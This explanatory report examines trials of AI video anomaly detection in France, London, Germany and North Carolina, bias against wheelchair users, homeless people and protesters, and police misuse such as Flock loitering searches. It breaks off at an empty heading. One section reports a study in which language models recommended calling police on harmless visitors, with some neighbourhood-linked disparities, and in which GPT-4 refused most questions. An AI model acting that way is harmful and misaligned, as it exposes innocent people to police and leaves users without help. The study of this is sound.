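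Abandoned objects are hard to detect because the software has to relate each bag to its owner, who may be standing just outside the picture or sitting down in clothes the colour of the floor. An abandoned bag also looks attended as soon as a stranger stops beside it, because the software couldn't tell one person from another. It detected bags best when the area around them was empty, which is rare in a busy station. It sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, including homeless people, for objects.

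Fall and fire detection gave the worst results. The Paris police tried fall detection during set-up and dropped it because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. Both products mistook car headlights, flashing beacons and illuminated signs for fire.

Detection of crowd movement was barely tested. RATP set the speed threshold so high that the software raised no alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF recorded only two. The few results suggest that the software confused a rush with a group calmly walking the same way, so the two correct alerts in the table are very weak evidence that this kind of detection works.

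### Too many alarms in Cannes

During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras in Cannes raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms and sent nobody out. The firearm detector responded to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies.

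The town did better at later events, after choosing lower cameras, raising the alarm thresholds and spending longer on set-up. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' weapons it had missed before. Another weapon alert sent officers to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana somebody had won at a stall. At a marathon in between, the direction detector was working the wrong way round, and the supplier didn't fix it in time.

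These changes improved the results even though the software's ability to learn stayed the same, so some of the failures at the festival came from a rushed installation. The Comité d'évaluation found similar problems elsewhere. The national testing laboratory had compared five products on specially made footage before the contracts were awarded, but its results generally differed from those in the field. Staff had set up many cameras in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off. Cameras connected by 4G sometimes sent too few images per second, and detection was much weaker at night.

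### What the French alerts led to

According to the committee, extremely few interventions depended on the software. It counted one by the Paris police, seven by SNCF and the visit to the funfair in Cannes. RATP passed 62 cases to its control room during the trial, and a few of these led staff to intervene. The police also reported that 55 detections during the Paralympics had enabled the command room to act, but they were evidently using a looser standard.

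The Olympics were a poor test of the software's usefulness because police, soldiers and volunteers were already watching almost everywhere. The software helped more at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where it monitored a large closed area with no permanent patrol. Police could check alerts with drones and reach the area by bicycle. Branches, animals and insects caused many false alarms. SNCF did not use the software in stations that had plenty of security staff or in stations where nobody could have arrived in time. An owner can use both criteria to choose sites.

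Little is known about the events the software missed. SNCF compared its alerts with its incident log and found no missed event of the kinds its cameras were set to detect. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols, and a check requested by the committee confirmed that no other patrols had entered the area that day. The committee would have liked staff to test the software by leaving bags and entering closed areas.

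Later assessments of these results differ. In 2025, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found them too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, found the tool interesting but thought it too early to judge, and supported an extension. Dumortier (2026) emphasises in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that parliament and the committee themselves found that the software made no significant contribution to the Games' security. The two readings are compatible, since software can contribute little during a trial that is too limited to settle whether to keep it. Deputies have returned to the subject in an Assemblée nationale opinion on the 2030 Winter Games.

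### Willesden Green Underground station

Transport for London (TfL) tested its system at a small station that had few staff and whose cameras were about 20 years old. WIRED obtained documents on the trial through a freedom of information request and reported on them in February 2024. The number of cameras is hidden in the main document, TfL's *Smart Stations*, but a passage about a breakdown mentions 24.

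The system generated more than 44,000 alerts in a year. It sent 19,000 to station supervisors, an average of 55 a day, and did not pass on the other 25,000 or so. The table shows the largest groups of alerts for which TfL gives a count. The counts include alerts from tests in which staff acted out the events.

| Event | Alerts or detections |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 |
| Entry to closed platforms or platform ends | Just over 7,000 |
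| People with prams | 4,276 |
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering in a sensitive area for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| People with excessive luggage | 226 |
| Stranded passengers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchair users | 59 |

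Supervisors could mark each alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. The report doesn't include totals for these labels, so readers can't work out what share of alerts were correct or useful. It includes only the share of alerts received that staff acknowledged, which was more than 60 per cent. Staff acknowledged some alerts hours or days later, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone responded in time.

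Accuracy depended heavily on local conditions. The fare evasion detector looked for two people passing through a gate together, and alerts rose sharply when parents took children to and from school. TfL corrected this by making the detector ignore people shorter than the gate. A rule based on the hour would have been worse, because it would have missed adults evading fares at school times and still flagged families at weekends.

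Another detector flagged anyone passing the gate at the end of a platform. Train drivers had to walk through it whenever a train ended its journey at the station, so TfL stopped monitoring one of the gates. Linking the alerts to the timetable might have let TfL keep monitoring that gate without flagging the drivers. Train times also matter for the bench alert, because a ten-minute wait may deserve attention when trains are frequent but is normal during a long delay.

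The same alert can also serve several purposes. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* explains that a long wait might mean a passenger was confused or needed help. TfL based some of its time limits on behaviour that had preceded suicide attempts on the network. A supervisor who sees only "bench, 10 minutes" doesn't know which of these possibilities to consider before approaching the person.

TfL switched off the bicycle and e-scooter detectors because the software couldn't tell an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. The litter detector was very accurate, but TfL disabled it too because staff found it so irritating. There wasn't enough footage of aggression to train the software, so the team had it detect raised arms instead, a gesture that staff could also use to call for help. At the request of night supervisors, all alerts except "person on track"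 were off when the station was closed.

Other alerts led supervisors to make many more announcements asking passengers to step back from the platform edge, and the system detected several falls after which people needed help. These results come from the team that ran the project. The team checked for missed events by acting out incidents and reviewing recordings, but its report gives no overall rate of missed events and no comparison with a similar station.

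### German police trials

The software in Mannheim and Hamburg comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. It analyses body movements and alerts police officers, who check the video. The software looks for movements such as blows, kicks and falls, according to *Intelligente Videoüberwachung an Kriminalitätsbrennpunkten in Mannheim gestartet* (2018), a notice of the Mannheim launch published by the detectives' union, Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter.

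Five years later, there were still no results from live use. In *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023), the state's interior ministry explains that developers used the alarms only to improve the software and kept no standard log of them. The ministry called the system's results "very reliable and robust", but nobody can check this claim without such a log.

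According to the document, the people who watch the same city's cameras spotted 552 incidents relevant to the police from January to October 2023, or nearly two a day. Officers responded immediately to 334, of which 185 were suspected crimes. Another 127 involved drunk or helpless people, medical emergencies and similar matters.

By April 2025, police were running a "black monitor", a screen that stays dark until the software detects something, alongside normal observation, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). The evaluation due in 2027 could measure what the software misses by comparing its alarms with the incidents that observers recorded independently. The comparison would have to leave out people lying on the ground in need of help, because state law limits the software to movements that suggest a crime. It would also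 miss any incident that both the observers and the software had overlooked.

Hamburg tested whether software trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere without further training. The trial used four existing cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft* lists hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers among the triggers. In three months, the software identified 11 incidents relevant to the police, including a dangerous assault. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, an agency report, quotes a spokesperson for the city's interior ministry as saying that the added value "can be considered a given".

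The eleven detections show that the software can find some real incidents on an unfamiliar square. Judging its value also requires the numbers of false alarms and missed incidents, and neither figure appears to have been published. Hamburg then planned another test, to run until September 2026. OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news reports, mentions cameras on a second square and one assault that police were able to interrupt or follow up quickly.

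Berlin's cameras are in and around the Kottbusser Tor underground station. The Village Україна's *У Берліні тестують ШІ-камери для відстеження «підозрілої» поведінки перехожих* (2026), which summarises a report in the magazine The Berliner, says the city plans more at Alexanderplatz, Görlitzer Park and a road bridge. The digital rights expert Michael Kolain doubts that the software can tell a play fight from a real one, or someone handing over a pretzel from someone selling drugs. Other critics expect offenders to move a few stations away. The party Die Linke puts the investment at about €2.5 million and running costs until 2030 at another €2.1 million.

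An evaluation in Berlin could test both objections by counting false alarms and comparing crime at neighbouring stations before and after August 2026. The public had little information beforehand. A speaker in the interior committee of Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, complained that details of the plans had so far come from tender documents.

### The Charlotte field study

*From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte installed on a community college campus with 13 indoor and three outdoor cameras. The system reduces each person to a skeleton of joints and scores sequences of movement. It sends an alert if the score passes a threshold in three consecutive batches of 30 frames, which is three seconds of footage at the cameras' normal rate. This rule filters out brief errors but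 may also filter out a single punch.

The study mainly measured speed and reliability. The system ran for 21 hours with all 16 cameras and for a week with eight. The researchers timed the alerts by having trained participants stage fights and by placing prohibited objects in view, repeating each type of test 50 times. Notifications came an average of 26.76 seconds after the system detected unusual behaviour.

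The accuracy figures come from published benchmarks, not from the campus. The behaviour detector's AUC of 0.85, for example, was measured on a public dataset. It is not known how many alerts on the campus were correct or how many real events the system missed. The later research on posture-based systems gives reason for caution, since fewer than 10 per cent of their alarms were correct on NWPU Campus, and the best system's AUC in the shop was far lower on real thefts than on acted ones.

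The French detectors for closed areas did much better than that, with 74 to 79 per cent of alerts correct. But their task was easier, because a person is either inside a marked zone or not, and hundreds of correct but unimportant detections of track workers raised their score. Similarly, the interior ministry in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg considered software for detecting people and objects good by 2023, but knew of no product on the open market that could reliably recognise movements such as blows.

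The campus system took the hour into account when counting people. Every five seconds, it compared the number in view with earlier counts for the same camera and hour, and flagged numbers more than two standard deviations above the mean. A separate display classed two people as "high occupancy" on a weekend and "normal" at the same hour on a weekday. The behaviour score did not adjust for the hour, so it treated running at midnight the same as running between classes.

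The counting rule can't report that a normally busy corridor is empty, because Yao and colleagues left out intervals with nobody in view. The system also checks 720 times an hour, so on a camera that always had someone in view, even ordinary counts that followed a bell curve would exceed the limit about 16 times an hour. An owner would need to require that a high count last several minutes before it triggers an alert.

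### People on railway tracks

A person on a railway track is in danger at almost any hour, and the track area can be marked on the camera image in advance. At SNCF, one alert led to a fine for someone in a closed tunnel, and another concerned a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, whom police stopped further along. The Comité d'évaluation judged the two most useful applications to be detecting entry to closed areas and movement in the wrong direction.

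Perspective causes many of the errors. In a flat picture, the head and chest of a person standing safely on a platform can appear over the track, and the software may report that the person is on it. Passengers getting on and off trains caused similar alerts at first. Using the position of the feet would help, but in a crowd the feet are often hidden. Narrowing the alarm zone also reduces false alarms, but the software may then miss somebody sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the side.

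Most people who enter the tracks do so at night, when the software works less well. Better lighting or a thermal camera may therefore help a railway more than a better algorithm. Delay also matters, because a train travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 450 metres in the 27 seconds the Charlotte system took to send an alert, and somebody then has to check the picture and warn the driver.

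The committee reports that RATP halved its response time after an alert, which is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring a safety outcome. None of them appears to have compared injuries or deaths with those at similar stations without the software. Such accidents are rare at any one station, so a comparison would need many stations over several years. A railway could get an earlier answer by having staff enter a closed track on unannounced nights and timing how long the control room takes to order trains to stop.

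### Dangerous crowding

Density alerts were among the most accurate in the French trial, but none required anyone to intervene. Operators had set high limits to avoid false alarms, and crowds mostly formed where staff were already present. All five of SNCF's density alerts were correct, but so small a sample is compatible with a true accuracy rate as low as 55 per cent. When serious crowding occurred at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it.

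The software also had trouble counting people who stood very close together, so its errors may grow as a crowd becomes more dangerous. Crowds also slowed the Charlotte system. With 12 camera feeds and the densest test footage, it processed only 4.56 frames a second, while the cameras recorded 30. Anyone buying a system for crowd safety should test it at the highest density the site might reach, with every camera running. They should also check that the cameras cover the stairs and exits where people could be crushed.

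## Checking who is flagged wrongly

Published results of these trials mostly count alarms by type of event, not by who set them off. A system with few false alarms overall can still raise many of them about one small group. This may happen because the group is rare in the reference footage or because the software detects its members badly. It may also happen because a rule flags conduct that some people can't avoid in public, or because the look of a neighbourhood affects the score.

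### Rare people and the overall alarm rate

Suppose a camera tracks 100,000 people, of whom 0.2 per cent use wheelchairs, and the owner sets the threshold to flag the rarest 0.5 per cent. If the system scores every wheelchair user as very unusual, it flags all 200 wheelchair users and only 300 of the other 99,800 people.

| | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 200 | 100% |
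| Everyone else | 99,800 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

The supplier could truthfully report that the system flags only one person in 200. The overall rate r is a weighted average,

r = g × r(group) + (1 − g) × r(others)

where g is the group's share of all the people tracked. The group's own rate can therefore be as high as r / g, up to a limit of 100 per cent. When a group's share is smaller than the overall alarm rate, as it is here, the overall rate can't rule out that the system flags every member. Cutting the overall rate to 0.1 per cent would still allow it to flag half of the wheelchair users.

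In the 24-hour campus count, a threshold of 6 flagged all nine riders of mobility scooters. This is the worst case, and a real system may do better if its features don't distinguish a wheelchair from other things on the pavement. On the UCSD walkway footage, a wheelchair counts as an anomaly, so a system scores higher for flagging one.

*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) measures such gaps with the disparate impact ratio, which divides the higher of two flagging rates by the lower. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and the wheelchair example gives about 333. Livanos and Davidson ran two detectors on 63,233 photographs of well-known people's faces, with 111 labels such as "beard" or "grey hair". More than 70 per cent of the ratios were below 1.2.

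The exceptions depended on both the software and the pictures. In a collection of celebrity photographs, an autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as everyone else. A different detector flagged them 1.27 times as often on the same photographs, and the autoencoder's ratio on the second collection was only 1.06. A supplier's fairness test at one site is therefore weak evidence of how fair the software will be at another.

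The average ratio was 1.4 for the celebrities, who came mostly from film, television and music, and 1.13 for the second collection, which also included politicians, athletes and criminals. Livanos and Davidson think that a narrower collection leads the detector to count a narrower range of people as normal. If the same holds for video, the risk is greater at a site whose reference footage shows mostly one kind of person, such as office staff on weekdays.

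No published study appears to report a video anomaly detector's false alarm rates by skin tone, age, disability or gait. The available evidence comes from components of these systems and from related software.

### Bodies that software detects badly

Most systems must detect people before scoring them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compares eight pedestrian detectors of the kind used in self-driving cars. All eight missed significantly more children than adults. In night footage from one collection, seven of the eight also missed significantly more women than men, but the daytime footage showed almost no such difference. Testing only on daytime footage can therefore miss this kind of bias.

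A person whom the detector misses completely can't trigger a false alarm, but the system also won't raise an alarm if that person falls onto a railway track. If the detector repeatedly loses and finds someone, the recorded path may contain sudden jumps that look like strange movement and trigger a false alarm.

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 images to test face detection. Detectors performed notably worse on Black people's faces. Leaving Black people out of the training images also widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Anomaly detectors usually look for whole bodies, so the gap may be a different size for them.

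Mobility aids cause a different kind of error. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) show how a widely used program for finding body joints places a wheelchair user's legs on the upper body, puts a shin on the wheel and misses a wheelchair dancer altogether. They attribute such failures to missing training data. A survey they cite examined 704 open datasets of human movement and found none that showed disabled people playing sports, performing or doing everyday tasks.

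*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) adds that tremor or spastic movement may confuse software that interprets gestures, and that a detector may misjudge the speed and path of someone who moves in an unexpected way. These are reasoned predictions rather than measurements. They matter here because many anomaly detectors score speed and path.

### Are pose-only systems fair?

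Pose-only systems, such as the one on the campus near Charlotte, score skeletons instead of pictures. Danesh Pazho and colleagues say that such methods "remove demographic biases". They make this claim while reviewing earlier work, as an argument for the approach and not as a test result.

Part of the argument is sound, because software that analyses the whole image can react to a person's appearance. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) used computer-generated people performing 20 actions and changed only their skin tone, keeping the movement, clothes and background the same. In one example, a model recognised a light-skinned figure's cartwheel but labelled the same cartwheel as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin.

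All three models the researchers tested this way changed some answers when the skin tone changed, and the most accurate model did so most often. But each model had 21 pairs of skin tones to compare, so about one pair per model would look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, almost no pair differed significantly. The models may be reacting to any small change in the picture, including a different shirt, rather than treating one skin tone worse. Scoring a skeleton instead of the picture would remove both effects.

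Earlier errors would remain, because the program that finds the person and the joints still works from the original picture. It can miss people in the dark or misplace a wheelchair user's legs. *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) makes the general point that a description of someone's movement depends on how reliably the software detects and tracks that person and estimates their pose.

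Cleaning the data can then remove the people with the least reliable skeletons. In their Charlotte dataset, Danesh Pazho and colleagues dropped any person for whom the software had low confidence in at least 9 of the 17 joints and facial points, though they filled some short gaps afterwards. A wheelchair can hide both hips, knees and ankles, and from behind the nose and eyes are hidden too, which brings the total to nine. The filter could therefore remove wheelchair users from the reference footage and make them look even rarer when the system is in use.

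A skeleton also contains personal information, such as a limp, a stoop, the effect of a walking frame on the arms, or a child's short limbs. A pose-only system may be less likely to react to skin colour but more likely to react to disability or age, because it analyses only movement.

"Pose-only" may also describe just one part of a product. The campus system that Yao and colleagues tested extracts features from the original pictures to recognise the same person on different cameras. A buyer should ask which parts of the system receive the original pictures and what those parts store.

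### Conduct that people can't take indoors

People without a home have to sleep, rest and wait in public, where a system may treat these acts as anomalies. The Charlotte dataset lists sleeping as abnormal behaviour, alongside punching and pickpocketing. Ramachandra and Jones count loitering and sitting on a bench as anomalies in Street Scene. A system can detect all of this conduct correctly and still put most of the burden of being flagged on homeless people, so improving its accuracy won't help.

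Alarms can wrongly flag political activity in the same way. Mantini and colleagues argue that handing out fliers is less probable than walking past and so "arguably more anomalous". They also describe a crowd around a person holding a sign as unique in their footage. The reasoning is statistically correct, but a city that applied it to a public square would alert operators to every small protest.

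People who spend longer in view are also more likely to be flagged wrongly. Suppose the system raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of 10-second clips, whoever is in them. A commuter who crosses the view in 30 seconds has a 0.3 per cent chance of setting one off. A homeless person who sits there for eight hours appears in 2,880 clips and would set off about three false alarms a day on average. Real errors are less evenly spread, because a system that wrongly flags a seated person once will probably flag them again. An owner should therefore count false alarms per person as well as per clip.

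Vague categories also leave more room for prejudice. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven language models rank written emergency calls by priority, adding a single detail about a person's religion, gender or race to otherwise identical calls. The detail mattered most when the call contained no clear sign of a threat, such as a report of loitering or of someone walking alone. On average, religious appearance changed the ranking 2.4 times as much as race did. The study used text rather than video, but loitering alarms involve the same kind of ambiguity.

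### Home videos and calls to the police

A model that judges video can also react to the neighbourhood, which may be a proxy for race or income. Yang and Radke warn that a language model's common sense may introduce harmful bias based on people's appearance or the background. Jain, Calacci and Wilson looked for such effects in GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024). Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are out of date, but the study's design is still useful.

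The researchers used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, which residents had posted on Ring's neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators recorded the activity, the person's gender and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. They saw a theft or break-in in 39 per cent of the videos. In the others, the visitor waited at the entrance, left or talked to the resident.

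Each model received up to ten frames per video. It was asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the police should be called, and it answered each question three times. The instruction included the phrase "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" but not the location. The researchers compared the answers with the annotations and with census data on the area's racial make-up, age, income, house prices and home ownership.

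| Share of answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended the police, all videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Recommended the police, no crime in the video | 12% | 39% | 43% |
| Recommended the police, crime in a majority-white area | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| Recommended the police, crime in another area | 42% | 52% | 45% |

GPT-4's figures leave out its refusals, which made up 81 per cent of its responses to the police question.

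The models often recommended calling the police without identifying a crime. In one video, a person checks papers by a door. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer. GPT-4 identified no crime in one response, but when asked whether to call the police, it suggested that the person might be stealing mail and recommended a call.

The results for neighbourhoods are harder to interpret. When a video showed no crime, none of the models recommended calling the police at significantly different rates in majority-white areas and other areas. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police significantly more often in majority-white areas, so victims elsewhere would have received less help. Claude's rates were close, and GPT-4 recommended calling the police more often outside majority-white areas, but that difference could be due to chance.

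Jain and colleagues then used a regression to adjust for the activity, the time of day, the person and other features of the area. After this adjustment, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter areas. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of white residents, the recommendation rate fell by about 3 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.6 for Gemini. Claude's rate fell by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

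The study's conclusion that models favour calling the police in minority neighbourhoods therefore rests on the adjusted figures for two models, not on a plain count of false alarms. The regression explained only 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers. It left out clothing, objects and picture quality, any of which might account for part of the link with neighbourhoods.

Darker skin did not make any model significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was about 6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for dark-skinned people, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. Jain and colleagues suspect that skin tone had little effect because computer vision researchers have focused on it so much. They had not expected the neighbourhood result, and an audit limited to skin tone would have missed it.

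The recommendation rates would not apply to an ordinary doorbell camera. Residents had chosen to share these videos, mostly because they were worried about crime. The researchers also picked 15 per cent of the sample by hand to include enough dark-skinned people.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), which showed eight vision-language models 1,505 cropped photographs of faces and asked questions such as whether the person looked suspicious in a public place, posed a security threat or seemed capable of violence. Nobody can judge any of these from a face, so the correct answer was "Cannot tell".

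The average model answered the nine multiple-choice questions on law and security correctly 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 86 per cent, while Llama 3.2 scored 7 per cent. The average gaps between groups in unfavourable answers were small, at 2.1 percentage points for race, 1.8 for gender and 1.2 for age. The main fault was that many models judged people by their faces, regardless of group.

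A small gap between two rates can still be a large ratio. On health questions, 0.9 per cent of one model's answers about Black faces were unfavourable, compared with 0.1 per cent for Asian faces, a ninefold difference. But with 171 Asian faces and six questions, 0.1 per cent is a single answer, so the true ratio could be very different. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals.

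These results suggest that equal treatment and sound judgement need separate tests. They don't show whether newer models still react to neighbourhoods, because the photographs contained no streets, movement or events.

Models may also misread what some people are doing. In *VIGNETTE* (2025), three smaller vision-language models generally identified people and their activities more accurately for socially dominant groups. Accuracy was high for athletic and healthy people and much lower for people with certain disabilities. However, it was also poor for clean-shaven people and Germans, so the pattern was uneven.

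### Remedies and their costs

To find out which groups a system flags wrongly, its owner has to measure error rates by group. That requires recording the skin tone, age or disability of people in the footage, which creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to it. Without such labels, however, unequal error rates can go unnoticed. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested video models on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. The footage didn't support 13.6 per cent of the events reported by the system that did best on most measures. The annotators did not label race, gender or age, so the dataset's labels can't show whether these errors affected some groups more than others.

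One compromise is to label a sample of footage once, away from the live system, and keep only the totals. If a system wrongly flags 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the owner needs a sample of about 2,300 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Computer-generated people like those of Băltărețu and colleagues avoid the privacy problem, but they may not look enough like real people on camera.

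Checking the false-alarm rate for a small group calls for volunteers. If wheelchair users make 59 independent trips past the camera without a false alarm, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate for such trips is below about 5 per cent. If only one wheelchair user passes each week, waiting for 59 ordinary trips would take more than a year. The volunteers should include people with different wheelchairs, and others should walk the same routes for comparison.

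Adding footage of a rare group helps when the training data has too little of it. Huang and colleagues used a game engine to make 70,000 pictures of wheelchair users for each dataset, and training on them improved the detection of both people and their joints. The simulated people all have four limbs, so the method doesn't yet cover wheelchair users who have had an amputation.

If a model scores people by frequency, the owner can count each member of a rare group more than once. In the example of 100,000 people, a wheelchair user scores 6.2. Counting each wheelchair user twice lowers the score to 5.5, which is below a threshold of 6. But if the system treats everything about a wheelchair user as normal, it may also fail to flag one who has tipped over.

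A better remedy is to treat the wheelchair as context, so that the system scores

s = −ln p(movement | wheelchair user)

A wheelchair user who travels along the pavement at a usual speed then gets a low score, and one who tips over gets a high score. But the system must recognise wheelchairs reliably and needs enough footage of wheelchair users to learn how they normally move. It also has to classify people by disability all day, which some of them may find worse than an occasional false alarm.

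Setting alarm thresholds by place avoids the need to classify people. An owner could raise the threshold for a corner where homeless people usually sit, which would reduce false alarms about them. But this would also make the system slower to detect an attack on them, and they may need that protection more than most people. The owner should therefore raise the threshold only for the event that causes the false alarms, such as a long stay, and leave the threshold for violence unchanged.

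Removing an event type is the simplest remedy and the easiest to check, because a system without a loitering alarm can't flag anyone for loitering. Whether removal does harm depends on what the alarm was finding. At Willesden Green, long waits could be a sign that a passenger was confused or suicidal, so removing the alarm might leave someone without help. An owner can count how many past loitering alarms led to useful action. If hardly any did, the owner should remove the alarm. If the useful ones were mostly about welfare, the owner could keep the alarm only at the platform edge and send it to staff trained to help.

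### Comparison with human operators

Supporters of these systems can reply that people are biased too. For *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), Norris and Armstrong spent almost 600 hours observing operators in three British control rooms. The operators watched young men, and black people in particular, far more than their share of the population would suggest. Often they had no obvious reason to watch someone based on that person's conduct, and this was about twice as common for black people as for white people.

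The study is strong evidence that human monitoring isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that software would do better. Jain and colleagues also left it to later research to compare the models with people, although they doubted that residents would call the police about harmless visitors as often as Gemini and Claude recommended.

Settling the question for a site would require operators and the software to judge the same footage. Operators would watch it as usual, but without alarms, and mark whom they would follow or report. The software would score it separately. A panel that had seen neither result would then decide which events deserved attention, and the owner could compare the operators' and the software's errors by group. The footage should include long ordinary stretches, because operators choose whom to watch mostly when nothing is happening.

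The comparison also needs a third arm in which operators check the system's alarms, since most sites would use it that way. Bias in the software and bias in the operators can multiply. If the software wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, and operators wrongly confirm twice the share of that group's false alarms, the group faces four times as many unjustified responses. But careful operators could cancel out much of the software's bias.

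A live trial could alternate weeks with and without alarms and count unjustified stops in each. Researchers would have to pool results from several sites, because a month at one site would show little. In the earlier example of 100 cameras with the stricter threshold, operators forwarded two false alarms a day, or about 60 a month. If all groups were treated equally, a group that made up 10 per cent of passers-by would account for only about six of them.

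## How these systems are misused

A system can make few errors about any group and still be used for a bad purpose. In misuse, unlike error, the software does what its operator wants. If an alarm for people holding banners goes off at a beach towel, that is an error, but using the same alarm to report protesters on a square to the police is misuse, and a more accurate detector would report more of them.

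People disagree about which purposes are legitimate. The clearest cases of misuse are alarms or searches that target lawful protest, an ethnic or religious group, or someone an official has a private interest in. Using cameras for a purpose that residents had not heard about when they were installed is more debatable, since the new purpose may be a good one.

### Who sets the norm

Police who want to follow somebody on camera usually start with a name, a face or a number plate. An alarm for abnormal behaviour needs none of these, because it checks everyone in view. That helps when a stranger falls onto a railway track, but it is also useful to an authority looking for critics it hasn't yet identified.

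Because the score s = −ln p(x | c) measures only rarity, whoever chooses the reference footage, the context and the threshold has a lot of influence over what raises an alarm. Suppose a few people protest in a square for an hour every Saturday at 14:00, and the owner records the square for 12 weeks, or 2,016 hours.

| Owner's choice | Score for the protest | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each hour of the week | 0 | No |
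| One model for all hours | 5.1 | Only with a threshold below 5.1 |
| Protests removed from the reference footage | Very high | Yes |

An owner could defend any of these choices on technical grounds. Ramachandra and Jones used the third method for research when they made jaywalking count as abnormal by leaving it out of their training clips.

Changing opening hours has the same effect. If 40 people usually sit in a park between 20:00 and 22:00, a council that moves closing time from 22:00 to 20:00 creates up to 40 new alarms an evening. All of them are correct under the new rule, although nobody in the park has changed their behaviour.

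### Loitering searches on Flock cameras

Flock Safety supplies US police with cameras and licence plate readers, and its network has more than 120,000 of them. Officers who search the footage choose an offence from a menu that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reported more than 1,200 searches in that category, based on police records from Plano, a small town in Illinois. The subheading of *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) mistakenly refers to 1,200 cameras instead of searches, and one search can cover thousands of cameras.

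Officers ran these searches by hand, after they already had a suspicion or a report. The case shows how widely police will search when they can select loitering from a menu of reasons. It is not evidence about the accuracy of loitering alarms, because no software had flagged anyone for loitering.

Many of the searches were for particular vehicles, and others were for people on foot. Police in Norcross, Georgia, searched 6,098 camera networks at once. Officers in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 because somebody had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight". The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation logged a suspicious person at a planned protest site as the reason for one search. The bureau told Biddle that the search came from the state's fusion centre, an office that pools information from several agencies. Most of the loitering searches had no case number, which suggests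 they weren't part of a wider investigation. Flock did not respond to a request for comment.

The menu puts curfew, loitering and vagrancy in one category, so it is often impossible to tell from the logs whether a search was for a child out after curfew or a person sleeping rough. The national total of these searches is also unknown. Biddle considers the Plano searches a tiny fraction of it, but a nationwide search can appear in the log of every network it reaches. Plano's log may therefore already include many of the widest searches, and adding up several towns' logs would count some of them more than once.

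Flock also offers automatic alerts. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a company webinar in which the presenter suggests an alert for any car with multicoloured wheels that passes one of five cameras that night. The alert was meant to find people who might join an illegal street-racing event, but having coloured wheels is not a crime.

The same feature, called FreeForm, also searches recorded footage. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have used it at least hundreds of times to look for people, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some descriptions included race or signs of political affiliation. Neither article documents an automatic alarm for loitering, but going from a search to an alert is a small step because the tool accepts typed descriptions for both.

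### Alarms for banners, religion and ethnicity

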